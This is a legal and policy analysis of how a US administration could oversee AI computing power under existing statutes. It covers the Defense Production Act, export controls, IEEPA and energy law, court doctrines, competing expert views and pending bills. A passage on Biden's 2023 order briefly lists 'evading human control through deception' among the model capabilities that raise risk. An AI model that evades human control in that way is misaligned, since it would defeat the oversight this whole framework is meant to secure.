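# US executive powers for overseeing AI computing without new legislation

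## The four sources of power and the measures they might support

Congress has passed no statute for the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence, as it has for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, each of which has an agency that licenses and inspects. A US administration that wants to regulate that computing power without waiting for Congress must look for authority in laws passed to deal with wartime production, exports of military technology, foreign emergencies and the electricity supply. Whether those laws are enough depends a good deal on what the administration wants to do, because counting chips takes much less authority than switching them off.

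### Compute as a thing to regulate

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which sit by the thousand in data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute, comparing it with the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object with a finite capacity, and whoever holds it can shut others out. Officials can also count chips and use their known specifications to estimate their combined capacity, and the largest data centers draw so much power that they are hard to hide. Few firms make the chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depended on lithography machines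 that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Ownership is nearly as concentrated as manufacture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But most developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. A regulator who wants to know what OpenAI is training can therefore ask either OpenAI or the companies it rents from.

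Proposed rules rely mainly on two quantities, which are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators write it as a power of ten, such as the 10^26 operations at which a Biden-era proposal would have required a report. The second quantity, operations per second, measures the speed of a machine, usually a computing cluster, which is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places.

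In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defined a large-scale cluster as one with an internal network faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. That speed is equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. At top speed, such a cluster would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed; at 40 percent, the same run takes about 29 days. Officials could therefore count clusters to estimate what a company could train within a month or so, but they would need more information to learn what it did train.

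Overseeing compute is a weak way to control some dangers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a finished model can run on comparatively little hardware, and that a narrow model that needs little compute may still have dangerous capabilities. Better algorithms also achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated.

### Seven measures, from a report to a halt

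Compute oversight covers government measures that make the owners or users of large-scale compute report, obtain a license, admit inspectors, meet conditions or stop. An overseer might want any of these seven, which run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Reporting: a company tells the government that it owns a large cluster or plans a large training run, and gives the size.
2. Customer identification: a cloud company verifies and records who rents its machines, much as a bank does with its depositors. Lawyers call this a know-your-customer rule.
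3. Inspection: officials enter a data center, go through its records or question its staff, and so find out whether the reports are true.
4. Licensing: a company needs permission before it buys the chips, starts the training run or passes the model on.
5. Conditions on use: the company may go ahead if it accepts certain duties, for example safety tests or protection against theft.
6. A cap: nobody may exceed a set amount of compute, in one training run or in one cluster.
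7. A halt: a company must stop a training run, or cut off a customer, when the government tells it to.

The order is rough, since a license that an agency grants to every applicant is a lighter burden than an inspection that ties up a data center for a month. But licensing does differ from the measures up to and including inspection, which let the government collect information while the company carries on as planned. From licensing onward, an official can refuse permission. The Institute for Law & AI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* draws a similar line between tracking and licensing, and applies it to the hardware, the creation of a model and its release to others.

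It also matters whom a measure binds, because a law that reaches one party may not reach another. A cap could apply to the developer who runs the job or to the cloud company that rents out the machines. It could also be built into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe a mechanism that would physically limit the networking between chips so that nobody could assemble too large a cluster.

### The four sources of power

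Two surveys of existing law give overlapping lists of powers the executive might use to oversee AI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) lists the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934 as the possible legal bases for a mandatory review of AI models. The Institute for Law & AI put the Defense Production Act first among about a dozen authorities, followed by the export regulations and IEEPA. Neither list includes the statutes that authorize federal electricity regulation, which are relevant to AI because data centers need so much power.

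The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is meant to keep American industry able to supply what national defense requires. Title I lets the government allocate scarce goods and place "rated orders", which suppliers must put ahead of their other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains various other provisions, including Section 705, which lets the government demand information, records and inspections from companies. The powers belong to the president, who has delegated most of them to department heads. Using them does not require a declared emergency, but the president must consider the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The statute defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and space as well as the armed forces. To control how a material is distributed in the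 civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out both findings.

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the president signed a stopgap funding law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The text for that law in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the date to December 11, 2026. Four provisions do not expire, including one that covers voluntary agreements among companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

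The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It aims to keep them from strengthening rivals' militaries and to serve US foreign policy. Within the Commerce Department, BIS administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules apply when someone exports a controlled item, sends it from one foreign country to another, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's country (a deemed export). The president doesn't need to declare an emergency or make a special finding. Whether a license is necessary depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the EAR include a list of more than 3,000 items, along with a list of companies and individuals to whom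 exporters may not ship without permission. ECRA has no expiry date, unlike its predecessor. For most of the years from 2001 to 2018, presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring an emergency.

Congress designed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) for economic measures against foreign threats, and it is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. The president may then investigate, regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department does most of this work, and the Commerce Department handles some technology cases. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents can do so repeatedly and have renewed the first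 one, over Iran, every year since 1979.

Energy regulation rests mainly on the Federal Power Act, whose electricity provisions date from 1935 and are meant to secure reliable power at fair prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has up to five members, regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales, while the states control retail sales and most decisions about where to build. FERC acts when a utility files a new rate, when someone complains, or when the commission finds an existing rate or practice unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. The energy secretary can propose rules to FERC and, during an electricity emergency, can order power plants to run or grid operators to connect. Data centers are very large customers in this system. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Running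 them would take over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### From a statute to a letter

Each of these powers depends on Congress to delegate authority in a statute, the president to direct its use, and an agency to turn that direction into requirements that companies must obey. The president usually gives such directions by executive order. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. An order telling Commerce to license training runs would therefore have only as much legal force as the statute behind it.

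| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Usual procedure | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Mostly federal agencies; private parties where a statute gives the president power over them | Review by the White House budget office and the Justice Department, then publication | Any later president can revoke it |
| Rule | An agency | Everyone in the class it describes | Notice and comment, unless an exception applies | The agency replaces it, or a court or Congress strikes it down |
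| Order | An agency, sometimes the president | Usually named parties | Whatever the statute prescribes | It expires, the agency withdraws it or a court strikes it down |
| Letter | An agency official | The company that receives it | Whatever the existing regulation prescribes | The agency withdraws it or issues a rule in its place |

The best-known letter in this field is the "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license for a specific export.

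These instruments differ greatly in speed, as one episode under the DPA shows. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and large clusters. BIS, which already held the DPA's information power by delegation, sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, less than three months later. It did not publish its proposed rule for quarterly reports in the Federal Register until September 11, 2024. It gave the public until October 11 to comment, although it expected at most 15 companies to have anything to report. BIS had still not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

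Notice and comment is the ordinary way to make a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. A court can set it aside if the agency ignored a serious objection or gave no adequate explanation. The process often takes a year or more for a contested rule.

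Agencies have several ways to avoid the notice-and-comment procedure on national security matters. The APA exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and an agency may also skip the procedure for "good cause", for instance when delay would defeat the rule's purpose. ECRA exempts export controls from all of the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. BIS issued its October 2022 controls on advanced chips as an interim final rule, parts of which applied immediately, and took comments afterward. The DPA requires at least 30 days for comment, but an agency can waive this for a temporary rule if it finds urgent and compelling circumstances. FERC's rules for the electricity market ordinarily go through the full procedure.

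Even when an agency's action is exempt from the APA, a company can argue in court that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, although the second argument is hard to win without the APA. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington heard such a claim from a Chinese textile company on the export blacklist, and ruled for the government because the alleged error was not extreme enough. The APA does not apply directly to the president, but Richards points out that challengers can sue the officials who carry out an order.

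### What judges ask

In April 1952, with a strike hours away and the Korean War under way, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had provided two ways to take private property for defense, one of them in the DPA, but the government conceded that it had not met the conditions for either. It considered the DPA's procedure too slow and cumbersome for the crisis.

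Judges still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. A president has the most power when acting with authorization from Congress, express or implied. Where Congress has been silent, the president works in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on circumstances. A president who acts against the will of Congress can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and will usually lose. The legality of compute oversight therefore depends almost entirely on how statutes are read. The president's legal position is strongest if the DPA or ECRA really covers a measure. If neither does, calling the measure a matter of national security will not make it lawful, since Truman lost even though the country was at war.

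Judges must now find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. They may give weight to an agency's expertise, but they need not defer to it. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency acted reasonably within them. Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", which looks like an express grant of discretion. The Court also based its rule largely on the text of the APA, so the rule's force is less certain where Congress has exempted an action from the APA.

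The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for the government. When an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance, it must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just plausible statutory text. The Court gave the doctrine its name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan that relied on a seldom-used clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's power generation away from coal. The justices considered the size of the claimed power, its novelty under an old statute, and whether Congress had considered similar measures and declined to pass them. A company challenging a licensing rule could argue that the claimed power is vast, since Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The government would answer that foreign affairs and defense are different. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that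 the Court had never applied the doctrine in those fields, and the justices disagreed on this point in their 2026 ruling on tariffs under IEEPA.

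## Three views of how far existing law reaches

The argument over these statutes took shape after October 2023, when President Biden invoked the DPA to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department. Some lawyers thought existing law could meet part of the need until Congress passed something better. Others objected that the president had turned a law for producing defense goods into a law for supervising software. A third group has grown since June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two AI models made by the company Anthropic. This group worries less about whether the government has such powers, since officials have already used them, than about the lack of rules from Congress on when and how to use them.

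### A bridge until Congress acts

The most careful case for using existing law until Congress acts is the July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The institute asked whether existing law would let the government track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and the release of those models. Its short answer was "no." It argued that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, and that a president should hardly ever create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress. But new legislation might be years away, so the institute also asked what the government could do in the meantime.

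It ranked the available authorities by likely usefulness, from the realistic to the far-fetched, and deliberately included too many. It also estimated how likely the government was to use each one. It declined to guess whether a measure would survive a lawsuit, since that would depend on how officials designed it. These authorities came at the top:

| Authority | What it might support | The institute's 2024 estimate of use |
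|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Tracking chips and training; licensing chips, training and release | Already in use for reports on training; reasonably likely to serve again |
| Export Administration Regulations | Licensing chips, training and release | Already in use for chips; new uses likely soon |
| IEEPA | Tracking and licensing chips and training; licensing release | Already in use for checks on cloud customers |
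| Communications Act, Section 606(c) | The same as IEEPA | Unlikely |
| Conditions on federal grants and contracts | Tracking and licensing chips and training; licensing release | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consumer protection | Tracking and licensing training; licensing release | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |

The forecast about export controls came true within two years. Section 606(c) lets the president, during an emergency, close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves. The forecast about that section has also been right so far, since nobody has tried to use it on a data center.

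Federal purchasing illustrates the institute's method. The Procurement Act lets the president set purchasing policy for the whole government, and courts usually require only a "reasonably close nexus" between the policy and an economical, efficient purchasing system. The government could therefore add a clause to its AI contracts that forbids contractors to release a powerful model before it has been reviewed. Because a developer could avoid this clause by giving up federal business, the institute suggested a second one barring contractors from dealing with companies that refused the conditions. It called the second clause novel and aggressive but thought it would probably survive in court.

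The memorandum describes a similar opportunity at the FTC, which has sued companies for careless data security as an "unfair" business practice. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and in several the company had to delete models built on illegally collected data. Settlements from suits against reckless AI developers could gradually create something like a licensing system. The institute also points to the DPA's provision on voluntary agreements, which gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they act under a plan the president has approved. AI companies could use it to agree on a pace for larger training runs.

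The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the group Governing for Impact took a bolder view in *The White House* (2024), a chapter on presidential powers. They complained that the government had barely looked at its own powers. In 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to list the statutes under which they could regulate AI, but apart from the health department, agencies had generally failed to do so. The two groups offered their proposals as options that needed further vetting, but they thought agencies should use their existing authority without waiting for Congress.

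Their main argument is that Section 705, the DPA's information power, reaches at least those AI applications that seriously threaten the electricity grid, the water supply or the wider economy. The president may use this power when he finds it necessary to administer the act. The act serves national defense, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. That term covers any physical or computer system whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. On this reading, Biden could have demanded information about models already on the market and asked for much more than training details and test results.

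Courts have restricted presidential power over contractors more than the institute's memorandum might suggest. As the Center for American Progress acknowledged, three federal appeals courts blocked Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, and one of them relied on the major questions doctrine. Another appeals court upheld his minimum wage for contractors as it applied to seasonal recreation workers. The think tank argued that rules for a contractor's AI tools would be safer because they would not govern employees' private conduct. That distinction helps more with rules for hiring software than with a clause about what an AI developer may release to the general public, because such a clause has little to do with what the government is buying.

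The Washington Times (2024) reported a blunter, political argument from a House hearing. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, defended Biden's order by saying that "this is not a serious Congress" and that the president had an obligation to act if lawmakers would not act on something so urgent. Congressional inaction may give a president good reason to look for authority in existing statutes, but it doesn't expand what those statutes permit, as the Supreme Court showed when it blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

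### A production law turned to supervision

At the same hearing, in March 2024, Neil Chilson argued the opposite case to the subcommittee. Chilson was a former chief technologist of the FTC, by then at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) accepted parts of Biden's order. He said the president could direct how the government itself used AI, and could ask agencies to gather information or apply powers they already had. But he argued that the president could not use the DPA to impose duties on private developers.

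Chilson argued that Congress meant the act to guard against one specific danger, that American industry might fail to supply what defense and disaster recovery require. Officials normally use Section 705 to survey an industry and learn where to spend money on expanding it. Biden's order did not expand any industry, and Chilson saw no shortage to fix, because AI was advancing quickly and the United States led the field. He said the order would produce paperwork and set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

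The Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but it conceded two points about the history. Earlier surveys each covered an industry at a single moment, while Biden's order called for ongoing reports. And when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on private business. Neither point binds a court, but both would help a company show how unusual the order was.

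Chilson's other two arguments are weaker. He said that Congress was already considering AI legislation, citing a count of 78 active bills, and that the president could not preempt its decision. But a bill that has not passed takes no power away from the president, and if Section 705 does cover the reports, Congress made its decision long ago. He also said that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, but one of the act's supply provisions refers to meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency."

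That quotation comes from a more exacting critic, Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra accepts that Section 705 gives the president wide discretion, but argues that it covers only the "enforcement or administration" of the DPA, so every demand for information must serve something else in the act. Biden's order mentioned fraud, bias, lost jobs and weak competition, which have no obvious place in the act. By the same standard, she thinks Trump overstepped when he used the DPA to keep meat plants open during the pandemic, and Biden when he used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

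Mehra then sets out how a president could lawfully use the DPA on AI. She borrows a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about President Clinton's use of the Procurement Act, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. An AI order would have to show a concrete link to national defense, name specific threats, and impose measures that meet a tangible defense need. It might protect the supply of chips for military systems, or require developers to test and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. Mehra would therefore allow an order on how a private company trains its models, which is more intrusive than a request for a report, and her objection to Biden is mainly to the reasons he gave.

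Other critics worry about the consequences of the practice. Jennifer Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the 2024 hearing that Biden's order changed the American approach to technology and raised separation-of-powers concerns. The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, called the reporting duty a "backdoor licensing regime." NTU feared that companies would hesitate to build chip factories in the United States if any president could declare their products a defense matter and restrict them. It asked Congress to define the act's uses more narrowly, vote on new interpretations, and set a time limit on those that go beyond direct defense needs.

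Some of the factual premises are now outdated. NTU thought the link between AI and national defense was barely provable, and doubted that even the most advanced models could help with hacking or biological warfare. Anthropic's Mythos model can now find and exploit security flaws in computer systems, which makes the connection to infrastructure much easier to draw than it was under Biden. The argument about the DPA's purpose does not depend on how capable the models are, and Cato still makes it. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool that both parties use to subsidize the industries they favor.

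### Powers that work, with no rules for using them

The Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Three days after the letter arrived, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that its legal basis was plausible, since export rules cover intangible technology as well as goods. He was more doubtful about the letter's breadth. The rules best fit model weights, the stored numbers that make up a model, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet, and it is far from clear that answering a foreign customer counts as an export.

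Rozenshtein suggested that some dangerous answers might qualify as controlled technology. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes this because the letter named the models, not any particular answers. Rozenshtein's main complaint was that, even if the department had the power, it acted on disputed facts and without a published standard, against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. He concluded that Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch models on and off.

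By August, Adam Conner was arguing more broadly, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the letter had changed the meaning of every later request. The administration called its program for reviewing new models "voluntary", but he argued that no company could treat it that way after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Outsiders could not check the program because the White House would not publish its terms. Conner imagined officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or a president holding back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but his argument does not depend on it, because his point is that no current rule would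 bring such conduct to light.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Those checks would apply whichever statute the president used. They would make the most difference to export controls, which ECRA shields from ordinary judicial review.

### Common ground, and who has moved

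These positions overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. The institute thinks existing law can support pieces of a system, NTU thinks it should not, and Conner thinks it already does, but does so badly. All of them want Congress to write the rules, although NTU mostly wants rules that restrain the president. Mehra is the least hopeful about Congress. She expects it to struggle to pass serious restrictions and fears that if it succeeds, it will give broad powers to agencies that rely on the largest AI companies for expertise.

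The overlap is clearest in Cato's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier 2026). Like critics of executive overreach, Frazier doubts that Congress meant export controls to reach AI models. But he also objects that the government did not announce its own decision, that companies could not have foreseen it, and that it singled out one developer when others had models with similar abilities. He wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein often write together, so the agreement between their articles is unsurprising.

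The Center for American Progress has changed its position the most. In 2024 it urged the White House to plan for emergency action against dangerous models, and even to consider the president's inherent constitutional powers. In 2026 it wrote that no president should have sole control over the release of new models. The change stops short of a reversal, because the 2024 chapter already called for a process for notifying Congress and the public, and the 2026 article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But in 2024 the Center treated checks as part of good planning, and it now wants them in law after watching an administration it distrusts use the power.

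The Institute for Law & AI has turned to legislation, which is consistent with a memorandum that called for it from the first paragraph. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Institute's Charlie Bullock argued that the Great American AI Act was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, though he would oppose it as written because it would override too many state laws.

### What Congress has pending

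Congress has many AI bills before it, but none of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators also had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

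*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for frontier AI that had been put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan House bill on audits and incident reports, which its sponsors presented as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has lost its Republican co-leader for now, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.
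- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would put on a statutory footing roughly what the administration already does informally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to developing a model. Compute is the obvious input to limit.

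The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control. Even if the new Congress moves quickly, the executive branch will probably have to rely on existing law through 2027 and well into 2028.

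### Where the views part

The narrowest dispute is over what information the government may collect. The Center for American Progress and Mehra interpret the same words in Section 705 and agree that national defense includes critical infrastructure, but they disagree about how closely a report must relate to the DPA's other purposes. If it is enough that a model could help someone attack the grid, the government may ask about safety tests and protection against theft. If the report must help officials secure the supply of something, a count of chips and clusters easily qualifies, but a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice is harder to justify.

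It is less clear whether existing law reaches domestic activity, because IEEPA requires a foreign threat and export controls require an export. The Institute for Law & AI kept to cases with a foreign party, such as a safety evaluation before an American company sells its service abroad. The Center for American Progress went further in 2024 and asked whether a purely American model might fall under IEEPA because it runs on foreign-made chips. That theory is too broad. Foreign factories make most advanced chips, so it would bring much of the country's computing under a sanctions law, and IEEPA's test is the origin of the threat, not of the hardware. The Anthropic letter suggests that officials may not need the theory, because an order about foreigners can shut down a domestic service if the company cannot tell which customers are foreign.

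They also disagree about the drawbacks of acting quickly. The institute sees a letter that takes effect the day it arrives as a useful way around slow rulemaking. Mehra would expect judges to defer to a fast order if the president tied it to a foreign adversary, because Congress has given the president wide discretion in such cases and the Constitution gives him some of his own. Frazier thinks an order based on a statute can still fall short of legality if nobody could know the rule in advance and the government does not apply it to similar companies.

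The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order behind it, though critics in 2024 had feared that such measures would never end. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, complained that Biden's new powers had "no logical sunset," The Washington Times reported. Chilson's worry about precedent is better founded, because a later president can revive a claim of power as easily as drop it. NTU proposes that Congress write time limits into the DPA when it next renews the law.

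## Can the Defense Production Act require reports on training runs and computing clusters?

Of the possible measures for overseeing AI computing, a reporting requirement has the strongest basis in existing law. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports from almost anyone, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used it to survey whole industries. BIS used it on AI developers in January 2024, and no developer is known to have challenged it in court. The power is strongest for questions about how much hardware a company has and what it is training, and more doubtful for questions about whether the finished model is dangerous.

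### What Section 705 lets the government demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555), which covers investigations, records, reports and subpoenas, applies to "any person", whether or not they do business with the government. The survey rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) define "person" to include universities, charities, labor unions and government agencies as well as companies. BIS may excuse a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, or has been in business for less than a year. Because BIS doesn't have to grant these exemptions, it can still survey a new AI laboratory, which can raise a billion dollars within months of its founding.

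Officials may ask for information, order people to file reports and keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". They may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so they can issue a standing rule or send a single letter. A data center's owner might have to supply an inventory of its chips, a diagram of the network connecting them, and the names of the customers who rent them. A promise of secrecy to those customers would not excuse the owner from responding, because BIS's rules put the duty to respond above any private agreement.

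Physical inspections are harder to require than reports. The statute mentions premises, but BIS's survey rules deal with questionnaires and contain no procedure for a visit. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution requires federal safety inspectors to get a warrant before entering a workplace without the owner's consent. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because inspectors can rely on a neutral inspection plan and need not suspect a crime. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but data centers have no comparable history of regulation, so BIS would probably need consent or a warrant.

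The statute gives the president wide discretion over what to ask, but the main legal limit is that every demand must help to carry out or enforce the DPA itself. In 2003 Congress added that this authority "includes" collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The government can therefore justify a question in two ways. It can connect the question to another DPA power, as BIS did in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) that relies on Section 705 to make suppliers keep records of their rated orders for at least three years. Or it can ask the question as part of an industry study, even if it plans no rated order or subsidy.

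The statute also sets two conditions for each inquiry. A competent official must first define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The second condition could hinder a new demand for safety test results. If officials already receive those results through the administration's voluntary reviews of new models, a company could argue that a compulsory request duplicates them.

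Officials may not publish what they collect if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. BIS treats every survey response as confidential without being asked. An official who willfully leaks one, like a company that willfully refuses to answer, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000 for an offense of this grade, still trivial for a frontier developer. BIS has better leverage in the courts, because it can issue a subpoena and ask a federal judge to enforce it, and a company that defies the judge is in contempt.

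### How BIS normally uses the power

The most recent example, which is unrelated to AI, is a compulsory survey of about 500 firms in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). BIS and the Department of War (formerly Defense) began it on November 16, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), officials want to know why qualifying printed parts for military use takes so long and costs so much. They are asking about capital spending, machine utilization, metal powder supplies and software. The answers will inform purchasing policy, common qualification standards for the armed services and investment decisions.

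The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used Section 705 to survey the chip industry. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that organizations that support the design, production or distribution of microelectronics in the United States had to respond. The Commerce Department was also trying to find out who uses older types of chips, because it feared that Chinese factories would flood the market with them. That concern is as much about trade as about military supply, which suggests that BIS takes a broad view of what an industrial study may cover.

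These surveys are routine and undemanding. BIS estimated in a Federal Register notice that 28,000 respondents would each spend eight to 14 hours on their answers. Another notice lists the usual topics, including employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, and gives the frequency as "on occasion". Before Biden's order, BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

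### The AI reports of 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

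These companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from interference. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies separately, under IEEPA.

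BIS issued its compulsory survey in January 2024, two days before the deadline. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. The government could therefore collect results but not easily compare them. By July, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department had publicly released no details of the reporting duty beyond statements on social media.

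In September BIS proposed to turn the single survey into a permanent system. Its proposal in the Federal Register would have worked as follows:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, in the past quarter or planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
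3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

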